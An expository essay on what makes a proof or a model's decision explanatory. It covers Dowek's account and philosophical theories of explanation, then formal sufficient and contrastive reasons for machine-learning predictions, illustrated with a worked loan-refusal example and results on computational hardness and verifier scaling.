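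Removing cuts can make a proof far longer. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* illustrates this with the claim that a number is "feasible", roughly that we can build it up in a manageable way. Counting up to 65,536 in ones takes 65,536 steps. Given the rule that the product of two feasible numbers is feasible, we can reach it from 2 in four squarings (4, 16, 256, 65,536). General lemmas with several layers of quantifiers, combined by cuts, shorten such proofs much further. Proof theorists have begun to use tools of this kind to study AI-generated proofs, as in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

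### The loan clerk and the moon

The clerk who refuses a loan for lack of a guarantor gives an explanation in this sense. The bank's rule is the general statement, taken as an axiom, and the clerk applies it to the customer's case.

Dowek applies the same reading to image classifiers. Suppose engineers train a model on landscape pictures to tell a crescent moon from a full moon. They explain why it classified a picture as "crescent" by pointing to the small square of the image that shows the moon. For Dowek, pointing to the square amounts to a general statement, of which this picture is one instance: any image that contains this square most likely shows a crescent moon, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

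However, pointing at the square only proposes the general statement. Someone still has to prove it, or at least test it by pasting the square into other landscapes. If the model answers "full moon" for some of them, the statement is false of the model, even if a person would see the crescent every time. Researchers have made such rules exact by defining a sufficient reason as a smallest set of input values that guarantees a model's prediction whatever the other inputs are.

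### Explanations as programs

Dowek's second form replaces proofs with algorithms. In the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov interpretation, a proof of "for every x, A[x]" is an algorithm that takes any u and returns a proof of A[u]. A cut is then such an algorithm together with an input. Dowek therefore defines an explanation of a statement as an algorithm paired with an input value, where the algorithm returns a proof of the statement when run on that input.

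This version also covers everyday cases. Suppose the postman delivers a book. The book is proof that a book has arrived, but it doesn't explain why. The explanation combines a bookshop, which Dowek treats as an algorithm that turns orders into deliveries, with the order someone placed yesterday.

Dowek then raises what he calls the weather forecast paradox. The forecasting program and today's sensor readings are also an algorithm and an input that yield a proof, so the forecast would have an explanation after all. His third form excludes the forecast by requiring the program to be small and fast enough for a person to trace. Explanations now come in degrees, and shorter, faster programs give deeper ones.

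Dowek suggests a precise test for an explanation, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A program and its input count as an explanation of a statement if together they are shorter than the statement. Kolmogorov complexity also appears in work on how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter.

### Empty generalisations

Proofs that satisfy the first form trivially are easy to construct, though Dowek does not discuss them. Multiplying both sides of 7678 × 3706 = 28454668 by n gives 7678 × 3706 × n = 28454668 × n, which is true for every number n and has a generic proof. Setting n = 1 then produces a cut on the universal quantifier, but the resulting proof explains the product no better than the original long multiplication did.

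Setting n = 4 gives 7678 × 14824 = 113818672 by the same steps that gave 444444444. So the logical form can't be what makes Carroll's proof explanatory. The difference seems to be that 444444444 has a striking feature that the general rule accounts for, while 113818672 has no such feature. Lange (2025), in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, builds this into his own account, in which a proof explains by showing where a salient feature of the result comes from. Salience depends on the context, but Lange argues that mathematicians in a given context mostly agree about what is salient.

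Empty generalisations are a problem for loan decisions too. A bank could explain any refusal with a rule that rejects everyone with exactly the applicant's income, age, address and employment history. The rule may be true of the bank's model, and the refusal follows from it. But the applicant could not use it to check for equal treatment or to improve the next application, two of Dowek's reasons for wanting explanations.

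### Trouble with the size threshold

The Kolmogorov threshold doesn't solve this problem, and it creates others that Dowek does not mention. The statement of the product of two random 1,000-digit numbers has about 4,000 digits, because it contains both factors and the result. A program for long multiplication needs perhaps a few hundred characters, and its input is the 2,000 digits of the factors, so the program and input together are much shorter than the statement. The program also runs in a fraction of a second. Under the threshold, the program and its input are therefore an explanation, but Dowek gives the multiplication of two arbitrary numbers as an example of a proof that explains nothing.

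Pseudo-random numbers raise the same problem. One generator starts with 1, then repeatedly multiplies by 16,807 and keeps the remainder on division by 2,147,483,647. The first results are 16807, 282475249 and 1622650073. A one-line program produces the first 100,000 results, which have close to a million digits in total, so the list easily passes the threshold. Dowek himself writes that it would be nonsense to try to explain why a pseudo-random number has the value it has. The program arguably explains the list as a whole, since it shows where the digits came from, but anyone who asks why the 500th entry has its value can only run the program and see that it does.

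The threshold also works poorly for the row of fours. "12345679×36=444444444" has 21 characters, and a program that proves the general statement is unlikely to be shorter. If we repeat the block 012345679 a thousand times and multiply by 36, the answer is a row of 9,000 fours, and the statement is so long that the same explanation passes. Kolmogorov complexity can vary by up to a fixed number of characters with the choice of programming language, so it gives meaningful comparisons only for long strings. A threshold based on it will reject good explanations of short statements and accept poor explanations of long ones.

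### How many cases are too many

Dowek acknowledges another weakness, that there is no sharp line between a proof with a few cases and one with many. He would still call a proof with 2 cases explanatory, and one with 12 less explanatory, but more so than one with 1,482. He compares this to the distinction between microscopic and macroscopic things, where a quark is microscopic and a whale is macroscopic even though nobody can say exactly where the line falls.

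Dowek's example is the equation x² = 1800, which has no whole-number solution. Since 42² = 1764 and 43² = 1849, every number up to 42 has a square that is too small, and every number from 43 on has one that is too large. This proof has two cases, and each is generic because squares grow as numbers grow. Another proof of the first case checks the 43 numbers from 0 to 42 separately. Dowek also describes a method for any polynomial equation in one unknown, which computes a bound beyond which no solution can exist and then tries every number up to that bound. For x² = 1800 the bound is 3,600, so the method tries 3,601 numbers. The method always gives the right answer, but in Dowek's view it never provides an explanation.

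Whether one argument covers every case may matter more than how many cases there are. Lange mentions a theorem about "calculator numbers", which are made by typing the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 951159. All sixteen are divisible by 37. Sixteen divisions prove it, but mathematicians who had seen only a case-by-case proof still asked whether it was a coincidence. A general argument shows that it isn't. The three digits are always evenly spaced, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is 1221 × (91a + 10d), which is divisible by 37 because 1221 is 33 × 37.

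Inoue and colleagues' proof is harder to classify. It uses many more configurations than Appel and Haken's, but they intend it to explain why large maps contain so many places to simplify. A program still has to sort over 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups and check them. Readers are supposed to follow the argument that the search misses nothing, and rely on a machine only to run the program. Judged by the number of cases, this proof would rank below Appel and Haken's, even though its general statement is stronger.

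### Laws of nature and the flagpole

Dowek's definition resembles the deductive-nomological model of scientific explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation in this model is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, we can explain why a sample of gas expanded by deducing it from the premises that someone heated the sample under constant pressure and that all gases expand when heated this way.

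Hempel had to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, this does not explain why one particular member is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, however. Dowek's demand for a generic proof suggests a reason to reject the generalisation about the board, since it can be established only by checking each member. But nobody has a purely logical proof of the gas law either, so it would have to be accepted as an axiom, like the bank's rule. A definition that accepts such axioms needs some way to exclude accidental generalisations from them.

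The best-known counterexample to the model is the flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ. We can use this law to deduce either length from the other, so Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions hold in both directions. Dowek's conditions also hold in both directions, because either deduction specialises a general formula and needs only a very short program.

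Dowek's account handles irrelevant premises somewhat better than the deductive-nomological model. All table salt that a witch has hexed dissolves in water, so under that model the hex can help to explain why a sample dissolved. Dowek prefers the more general intermediate statement, and "all table salt dissolves" is more general than "all hexed table salt dissolves". This ranks the explanation that cites the hex lower but does not rule it out.

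Philip Kitcher tried to deal with the flagpole by judging explanations together rather than one at a time. In his unificationist theory, the best explanations are those that derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with strict limits on what fits each pattern. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they formed and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add nothing, and it could not replace the first because many objects cast no shadow. So under this theory, deducing the flagpole's height from its shadow does not explain the height.

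The solution doesn't always work. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, and vice versa. Both patterns seem equally unified, but we normally think only the first explains anything.

### Explanatory proofs in mathematics

Kitcher's theory has a different problem with arithmetic. Long multiplication is a single strict pattern that yields endlessly many products, so it is hard to see why 7678 × 3706 = 28454668 should lack an explanation. Dowek's original judgement seems better here, though his threshold fails on the longer version. Kitcher designed the theory for whole bodies of knowledge and not for comparing individual proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) reports that when Hafner and Mancosu tried it on three ways of proving theorems about real closed fields, its predictions contradicted the judgements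 of mathematicians. (A real closed field is a number system that shares the basic algebraic properties of the real numbers.)

The mathematician Gregory Brumfiel's views support Dowek's. One can prove a theorem for the real numbers and then use a transfer principle to conclude that it holds for every real closed field. Brumfiel refused to use such proofs in his book because he thought they explained the result only for the real numbers. He wanted proofs that work uniformly for all real closed fields, which is close to what Dowek means by generic.

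Mark Steiner's 1978 account also starts from the idea that explanatory proofs generalise. Steiner held that an explanatory proof uses a characterising property, one that singles out an object within a family of similar objects. When we change the property, the proof should change with it and yield a related theorem about another member of the family. The row of fours fits this account well. The property of 9 that matters is that it is one less than the base, and moving to base 8 turns the proof into one about 7 and 123457. Steiner's account therefore captures the proof's dependence on the particular numbers involved, which the bare form of a cut does not. The second step in the empty generalisation of 7678 × 3706 has no such dependence, since multiplying both sides by n works for any equation.

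But Steiner left "family" undefined. If all pairs of whole numbers form a family, then long multiplication would count as explanatory, because it changes with the numbers and yields a new theorem each time. Resnik and Kushner objected that whether a proof explains depends on context, and Hafner and Mancosu found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit Steiner's account.

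### Whether general claims explain their instances

Every version of Dowek's definition assumes that a general statement can explain its instances. Many philosophers think that a general fact instead depends on its instances. They say that the instances ground the general fact, meaning that it holds in virtue of them. For example, if five marbles in an urn are black, that is because the first is black, the second is black, and so on.

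Lange thinks that grounds of this sort often fail to explain. The digit 7 occurs exactly 50,000 times in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. A proof that goes through the list and counts every 7 gives the grounds for this total, but it doesn't explain why the total is such a round number. Lange prefers a proof that adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, from 00000 to 99999. These 100,000 numbers contain 500,000 digits, and each of the ten digits occurs equally often, so each occurs 50,000 times. Adding the zeros doesn't change the number of sevens. But the zeros aren't part of the original fact, so a theory that equates explanations with grounds has trouble accounting for why they help. *Ground and Explanation in Mathematics* argues more generally that explanatory proofs tend not to work by brute force and often treat separate cases together.

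Dowek's definition gives the right result for the sevens example. The first proof checks 99,999 cases one by one. The second proves a claim about every digit from 1 to 9 with a single argument, then applies it to 7.

Francesca Poggiolesi defends a link between explanation and grounding that does not rely on counting instances. Poggiolesi and Genco (2023), in *Conceptual (and Hence Mathematical) Explanation, Conceptual Grounding and Proof*, model conceptual grounds on causes, so that an explanation states the grounds of a truth much as a causal explanation states the causes of an event. Poggiolesi (2023), in *Mathematical Explanations*, turns mathematicians' proofs into formal trees and argues that in the explanatory ones, conceptual complexity always increases from the assumptions to the conclusion. This gives explanations a direction, since complexity would decrease if such a proof were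 reversed. Dowek's account has no such direction, and he swaps 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 for the equivalent division. But Poggiolesi's account covers conceptual relations, not causal ones, so it doesn't settle the flagpole case.

The two accounts may conflict over the last step of a cut, which goes from a logically more complex statement ("for every n") to a simpler one ("for n = 4"). If complexity has to rise at every step, Poggiolesi's condition excludes the empty generalisation of 7678 × 3706, but also Carroll's trick. If only the concepts in the assumptions and the conclusion matter, it might allow both.

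The direction of dependence also affects the deeper explanation of 12345679 × 9, because Dowek proves the pattern of remainders by induction, showing that if it holds at one digit it holds at the next. Lange argued in 2009 that such proofs do not explain. An induction can start at 1, or it can start at 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If a general statement explains its instances, the cases of 1 and 5 would each help to explain the other. Hoeltje and colleagues replied that a universal statement does not explain its instances, which answers Lange's argument but conflicts with Dowek's definition. Alan Baker replied that the two kinds of induction are not equally explanatory. His reply fits Dowek's definition better, and it is plausible for long division, which always starts from the left.

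Whether a general statement explains a decision about a person may depend on where the statement comes from. If a bank has a written rule against accepting applicants without a guarantor, its clerk refuses each of them because of the rule. An analyst studying a learned system may instead notice that it has so far refused every applicant without a guarantor. This statement has the same form as the bank's rule, but it is true because of the individual refusals, so it cannot explain them. To explain them, the analyst would have to show from the model itself that a missing guarantor always leads to a refusal.

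## Finding the inputs that guarantee a single prediction

To show that a model always refuses applicants without a guarantor, an analyst has to cover every possible applicant without one, including people who have never applied. Many popular explanation tools instead fit a simpler model that imitates the original near one input, or pick out a few features that seem responsible. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, illustrate the danger with a fictional story about two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank refuses one of them and gives as its reasons an age of 30 to 45 and an income of 50,000 to 70,000. It approves the other and gives exactly the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that similar conflicts occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7 percent for some datasets and models.

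Another line of research defines explanations so that this cannot happen. Researchers treat the trained model as a mathematical function and prove statements about it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces this approach to the independent work of two teams.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Let f be the model and v the input we want to explain, with values v₁, …, vₙ for its n features. A set S of features guarantees the prediction if

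∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → f(x) = f(v).

In words, every input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same prediction, whatever its other values are. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set that meets this condition but would no longer meet it if we removed any one feature. The two friends could not have received the same sufficient reason, because the model would then have given them the same prediction.

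Fixing all the features always guarantees the prediction, but it gives only the trivial rule that the model rejects everyone with exactly the applicant's details. The condition that removing any feature must break the guarantee excludes this rule unless the model depends on every detail.

A contrastive reason is a set C of features that can change the prediction while everything else stays the same:

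∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and f(x) ≠ f(v).

Again, C must be minimal, so no smaller part of it is enough. A sufficient reason explains why the model made this prediction, while a contrastive reason explains why it didn't make a different one.

### A refusal worked by hand

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if and only if the applicant has

(a guarantor, or both an income and a steady job) and no past default.

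Ana has an income but no guarantor, no steady job and no past default, so the model refuses her. To find a sufficient reason, we start with all four of her values fixed and free them one at a time. If the model could then approve someone who matches the values still fixed, we fix the freed value again. Otherwise we leave it free. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call this the deletion algorithm.

| Value we try to free | Values still fixed | Could the model approve? | Result |
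|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No guarantor, no steady job, no default | No | Drop it |
| No guarantor | No steady job, no default | Yes, with a guarantor | Keep it |
| No steady job | No guarantor, no default | Yes, with an income and a steady job | Keep it |
| No default | No guarantor, no steady job | No | Drop it |

The result is {no guarantor, no steady job}. The model refuses everyone with these two values. This is a general statement of the kind Dowek asks for, proved from the model and then applied to Ana.

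The procedure took four checks, although four features have 16 subsets. One pass is enough because fixing more values can never undo a guarantee. We keep a value if freeing it would let the model approve someone. That person still matches the remaining fixed values after we free others, so we never have to retest a value we kept.

Ana's contrastive reasons are {guarantor} and {steady job}. The model would approve her if she found a guarantor and nothing else changed. A steady job would also be enough, because she already has an income.

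A contrastive reason shows only that some change to its features would alter the prediction if all the other features stayed fixed. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) propose a stronger kind of reason that also lists which existing values must stay the same. With a guarantor, Ana gets the loan as long as she has no default, even if she loses her income. With a steady job, she gets it only if she also keeps her income. The guarantor is therefore the safer route, which the contrastive reasons alone do not show.

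### Why each kind of reason determines the other

Ana's sufficient reason shares a feature with each of her contrastive reasons, and the same is true of any sufficient reason and contrastive reason for the same prediction. A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction as long as its values stay the same. Changing only the features in a contrastive reason can change the prediction, so at least one of those features must also be in the sufficient reason.

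Any set H that shares a feature with every contrastive reason guarantees the prediction. If it did not, some input would agree with v on H but get a different prediction. The features on which that input differs from v would all be outside H, and they would include a contrastive reason. H would then share no feature with that reason, which contradicts the choice of H.

A set of features "hits" another if they share a feature. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that hit every contrastive reason, and the contrastive reasons are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient reason. A set is minimal here if removing any of its features would make it miss at least one reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on results from the 1980s about diagnosing faults.

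This duality helps in finding a shortest sufficient reason, the one with the fewest features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often quicker to collect the contrastive reasons and compute a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each than to search for a shortest reason directly.

### Two reasons for one refusal

Ben has the same details as Ana, plus a past default. The model refuses him too, but now there are two sufficient reasons: {past default} and {no guarantor, no steady job}. His contrastive reasons are {past default, guarantor} and {past default, steady job}, because he would need to clear the default and also get either a guarantor or a steady job to be approved.

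Ben's case shows why the procedure frees values one at a time. If we free only the default or only the guarantor, the refusal is still guaranteed. If we freed both, the remaining values would also fit someone with a guarantor and no default, whom the model would approve.

The order of the tests determines which reason the procedure returns. If we try to free the past default last, we have already dropped everything else, so the result is {past default}. If we try to free it first, the lack of a guarantor and a steady job still guarantees the refusal, so we drop the default and end with {no guarantor, no steady job}. In practice, the lender probably sets the order and therefore chooses the explanation.

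Either reason alone can mislead Ben. If the lender mentions only the default and Ben shows that it was a clerical error, the model will still refuse him. If the lender mentions only the guarantor and the job, he may find a guarantor and still be refused. Both explanations are true, and a lender could pick whichever is harder to contest, unless the law on refusal notices prevents it. Requiring lenders to give the shortest reason would limit this choice, but in Ben's case it would select the default and leave out everything else he needs to fix.

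Giving all the reasons would be fairer, and it is easy when there are two, but their number can grow very quickly. For example, a model might check for ten pairs of possible problems and refuse an applicant exactly when at least one problem from every pair is present. An applicant with all twenty problems then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons, because any choice of one problem from each pair guarantees the refusal. The same applicant has only ten contrastive reasons, one for each pair, so the lender could give those instead.

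### Checking whether the prediction can still change

Each step of the deletion procedure checks whether the model could give a different prediction while certain values stay fixed. A small 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions even if every pixel is either black or white, so no program can try them all. Researchers instead write this check as a formula and pass it to an automated reasoner.

For yes-or-no features, the reasoner can be a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a formula true. Ana's last check becomes

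not guarantor, and not steady job, and (guarantor, or income and steady job), and not default.

Since there is no guarantor, the bracket requires a steady job, which the formula also rules out. The solver therefore finds no combination that works, so we can drop the value we were testing.

For a neural network, the formula must describe every unit. Most of this work concerns ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a network with one such unit. It takes two binary inputs, computes t = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0), and predicts 1 if t is above 0. For the input (1, 0), t is 0.5 and the prediction is 1. If we fix x₂ = 0 and free x₁, the solver finds the input (0, 0), for which t is 0 and the prediction changes, so x₁ must stay fixed. If we fix x₁ = 1 and free x₂, t is either 0.5 or 1.5 and the prediction cannot change, so the sufficient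 reason is {x₁ = 1}.

To handle the "max" in each unit, the solver adds a yes-or-no variable that records whether the unit is on or off. A network with 20 units can have about a million on-off patterns, and one with 100 units can have more than 10³⁰.

A quick calculation with intervals can sometimes avoid this search. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), then compares the scores a + b and a − b for two classes. The input is x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, which gives scores of 1.4 and 0.4. To test x₂, we let it range from 0.2 to 0.5. Then a lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and b between 0.2 and 0.5, so the first score is at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0. The first class always scores higher, so we can drop x₂ without calling a solver. If we instead start by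 letting x₁ range from 0 to 0.7, the intervals for the two scores overlap. This doesn't prove that the prediction can change, because the intervals ignore that a and b depend on the same inputs, so we need a solver to check. Here x₁ has to stay, since the two scores are equal whenever x₁ is at most 0.2.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) describes how a neural-network verifier computes bounds on the scores and searches for a counterexample, an input that changes the prediction. If neither settles whether the prediction can change, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and treats the cases "on" and "off" separately, which tightens the bounds. It repeats this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

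When time runs out, the safe choice is to keep the feature's value fixed. The final set still guarantees the prediction, but it may contain unnecessary features.

A counterexample is easier for someone else to check than a proof. Anyone with access to the model can run it once on the counterexample and see that the prediction changes. A proof must cover every input that matches the fixed values, so others usually have to run a verifier again or trust the one that produced it.

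### Easy and hard models

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the results to a leaf that holds the prediction. To check whether fixed values guarantee the prediction, a program follows the matching branch at each fixed feature and both branches at each free one. If all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction, the values guarantee it. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the deletion procedure is fast. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can also compute all the contrastive reasons of a prediction in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

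A tree needs such a procedure too, because the path to a leaf, though easy to read, often includes irrelevant answers. If a tree for the loan model asks about default, income, guarantor and job in that order, Ana's path lists all four values when two are enough to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that, in trees from state-of-the-art learning tools, often more than 80 percent of paths contained such redundancy.

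Finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Models that look as simple as trees can be harder to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that contrastive reasons are easy to compute for decision trees but intractable for decision lists and decision sets, which consist of if-then rules.

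A random forest takes a vote among many trees. It is easy to find which votes each tree could cast on its own, but the trees share features, so a single input may not be able to produce a given combination of votes. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) shows that checking whether a set of feature values guarantees a forest's prediction is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment. Confirming that the set is a sufficient reason also requires a counterexample for each feature in it, to show that none is redundant. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) proves that the two checks together are complete for the class Dᴾ, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) notes that later work extended this result to forests with weighted votes.

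Shortest reasons are even harder to find for forests and neural networks, because a program has to search for a small set of inputs and rule out every counterexample to each candidate. For both kinds of model, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves this for ReLU networks and shows that, for a network with n inputs, guaranteeing a reason within a factor of slightly less than √n of the shortest is just as hard.

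These results describe the worst case, and actual models are often easier. Marques-Silva points out that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, and that computing formal explanations for random forests has been faster than running heuristic tools. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that for decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit, even a shortest reason can be computed with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. The practical limit therefore depends mainly on how hard each call is, and for neural networks the calls quickly become very hard.

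### How far the methods scale

Gomes and colleagues computed exact reasons that hold over the full range of every input, but only for networks with three to eight layers of 3 to 16 units. One of their tests used 20 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network with six layers of eight units, their method took 2,513 seconds in total, or about two minutes per image, while an earlier method took 9,171 seconds. On the smallest networks their method was slower than the earlier one, probably because computing the intervals took more time than it saved.

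For larger networks, researchers settle for a weaker guarantee. They let each free input move by at most a small amount ε from its original value, instead of letting it take any value at all. If 0 is black and 1 is white, ε = 0.25 allows each free pixel to change by a quarter of the full range. De Palma and Urban used this guarantee to explain MNIST predictions by four networks:

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Average pixels in the reason, out of 784 | Average time per image |
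|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 units | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 units | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255, of which 94 undecided | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457, of which 249 undecided | 74 minutes |

The unit counts for the two convolutional networks are for slightly larger colour images, so the MNIST versions have somewhat fewer units. The averages for these networks come from only ten and three images, respectively. "Undecided" pixels are ones where the verifier ran out of time, so some may not be needed.

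On the seven-layer network, De Palma and Urban first kept each undecided pixel fixed, as in the standard procedure. The computation took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so all 452 pixels in the average reason were undecided. They then let undecided pixels keep varying in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and the verifier found one for each of 207 pixels. The reasons grew by about 1 percent, but they now separate pixels that can help to change the prediction from pixels whose effect is unknown.

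*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many inputs at once. It computes a limit on how far each input could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival class, then frees inputs as long as their combined effect cannot eliminate any of these leads. Adding up the effects avoids the mistake of freeing Ben's default and guarantor together. For one network that recognises traffic signs, the method produced reasons averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, the best earlier method, took 185 seconds and produced slightly larger reasons.

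Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels, with ε = 2/255. Their method finished where exact methods ran out of time or memory, with a main search of about 32 minutes per image, but it could free only 241 pixels on average. The reason it returns therefore covers about three quarters of the picture, which tells a person very little about why the network chose its label. Bassan and colleagues say that absolute guarantees are often criticised for producing explanations that are too large, and many researchers have turned to probabilistic versions that allow some exceptions.

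Even these networks are small by current standards. De Palma and Urban's largest has 17 million weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has tens of thousands of times as many. De Palma and Urban also expect text to require substantial changes to the methods, because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small ε.

### What a small region gives up

A guarantee within a small region does not support the general statement Dowek had in mind for the picture of the crescent moon. With ε = 0.05, a proof could show that slight changes to the landscape never alter the label as long as the square with the moon stays the same. The proof does not cover pasting the square into a different landscape, because that changes many pixels by much more than 0.05.

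The size of a reason also depends on ε. A set that guarantees the prediction in a large region also does so in any smaller region around the same input, so shrinking ε never lengthens the shortest reason. If the prediction is stable throughout the region, the reason is empty, because no pixel has to stay fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their main averages. De Palma and Urban tested their convolutional networks on MNIST at ε = 0.25, just above the 0.2 for which the networks had been trained to be stable. A short reason is therefore impressive only if we also know that ε was large.

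An unrestricted guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur, such as applicants in the loan model who have a steady job and no income. A reason may need extra features just to exclude such cases. Marques-Silva describes methods that add constraints on which inputs are possible, but those constraints have to be correct.

### What a guaranteed refusal doesn't justify

Exact reasons can settle some questions about irrelevant inputs. In Vandenburgh's example with z = x + 0.3xy, a method that divides credit among the inputs, such as Shapley values, may give some to y. When both inputs are 1, the only sufficient reason is {x = 1}, which correctly leaves y out. For the Covid classifier, one sufficient reason might include the left-or-right marker while another for the same prediction leaves it out, so the first would not prove that the model relies on the marker everywhere. If every sufficient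 reason included the marker, then by the duality, changing the marker alone could change the prediction, and a doctor would have good grounds to distrust the prediction.

But the definitions refer only to the function f, so they cannot show how a program computes it. For example, the stored table of primes and the trial-division program have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons for every number up to 100.

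The definitions also don't depend on whether a prediction is correct. The proof for Ana shows that the model refuses everyone without a guarantor and a steady job, but it doesn't justify refusing her. If the bank's model rejected people with brown eyes, the deletion procedure would return {brown eyes} with an equally valid proof.

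## Shortening an explanation and checking what is lost

Exact reasons are often too long for a person to use. Boumazouza and colleagues' reasons for traffic-sign predictions averaged 322 features. There are several ways to shorten a reason, but each loses part of the guarantee.

Ana's refusal is a small example of what can be lost when an explanation is shortened. The loan model approves anyone with no past default and either a guarantor or both an income and a steady job. Ana has an income and no past default, so the only exact reason for her refusal is {no guarantor, no steady job}.

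### Allowing exceptions

A probabilistic reason fixes the prediction for most matching inputs instead of all of them. A set S of features is enough if

P(f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) ≥ δ,

where δ is a threshold such as 0.85 and the inputs x come from some chosen distribution. Suppose each of the four features is independently "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2. An applicant without a guarantor then gets the loan only with an income, a steady job and no default, which has probability 1/8. "No guarantor" alone leads to refusal with probability 7/8, so we can drop the steady job from Ana's reason.

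The shorter reason no longer rules out contradictory explanations. One in eight applicants without a guarantor gets the loan, so a friend of Ana's could also lack a guarantor and be approved. The figure of 7/8 also depends on the distribution of applicants. Suppose that 90 percent of real applicants without a guarantor have both an income and a steady job, and that 95 percent of those have no default. The model then approves 85.5 percent of applicants without a guarantor, so "no guarantor" is a poor explanation for a refusal.

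Probabilistic reasons are also harder to find. The deletion procedure relied on fixing more values never undoing a guarantee, but fixing more values can lower a probability. Refusal has probability 7/8 given no guarantor, but only 3/4 given no guarantor and no default. If we run the procedure on Ana with δ = 0.85, in the same order as before, it returns {no guarantor, no steady job} and misses the shorter reason, {no guarantor}.

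Checking a probabilistic reason is easier. Anyone who can run the model can draw 1,000 random inputs that match the reason and count the refusals, which usually gives the probability to within a few percentage points. Anchors, a popular tool, reports rules of this kind. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes the two numbers that matter for such a rule. Precision is the probability that a matching input gets the same prediction, and coverage is the share of all inputs that match.

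### Leaving out inputs that never occur

Reasons can also get shorter if they only have to hold for plausible inputs. Suppose people act as guarantors only for applicants with steady jobs. Then an applicant without a steady job has no guarantor either, so "no steady job" is enough to ensure a refusal. That stops being true as soon as one parent acts as guarantor for an unemployed child.

Usually nobody can write down exactly which inputs are plausible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes reasons that only have to hold over a sample, such as the training data. A program can check such a reason by going through the sample, without a solver.

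But few records in a sample will match a long reason. If features are independent and evenly split between "yes" and "no", only about one record in 1,000 matches any ten given values, and that record may be the applicant's own. A reason with ten values could then pass the check just because no other record in the sample matched it, so it helps to ask how many others did.

### Leaving out what the recipient already knows

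In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a causal definition under which an explanation depends on what its recipient knows. In the basic version, the recipient knows how the causes work but not which facts hold. A set of facts A explains an outcome if:

- the outcome occurs in every situation that the recipient considers possible;
- in each of those situations where A holds, A is a cause of the outcome;
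- no smaller part of A meets the second condition;
- the recipient considers A possible but does not already know it.

Their test for whether A caused an outcome starts from the usual question of whether the outcome would have been different without A, and extends it to cases where a second cause would have produced the same outcome if A had not.

A loan officer knows the model and knows that it refused Ana, but has not seen her file. For this officer, "no guarantor and no steady job" is an explanation. "No steady job" alone is not, because Ana might have a guarantor and a past default, in which case lacking a steady job made no difference. If the officer already knows that Ana has no guarantor, "no steady job" is an explanation by itself.

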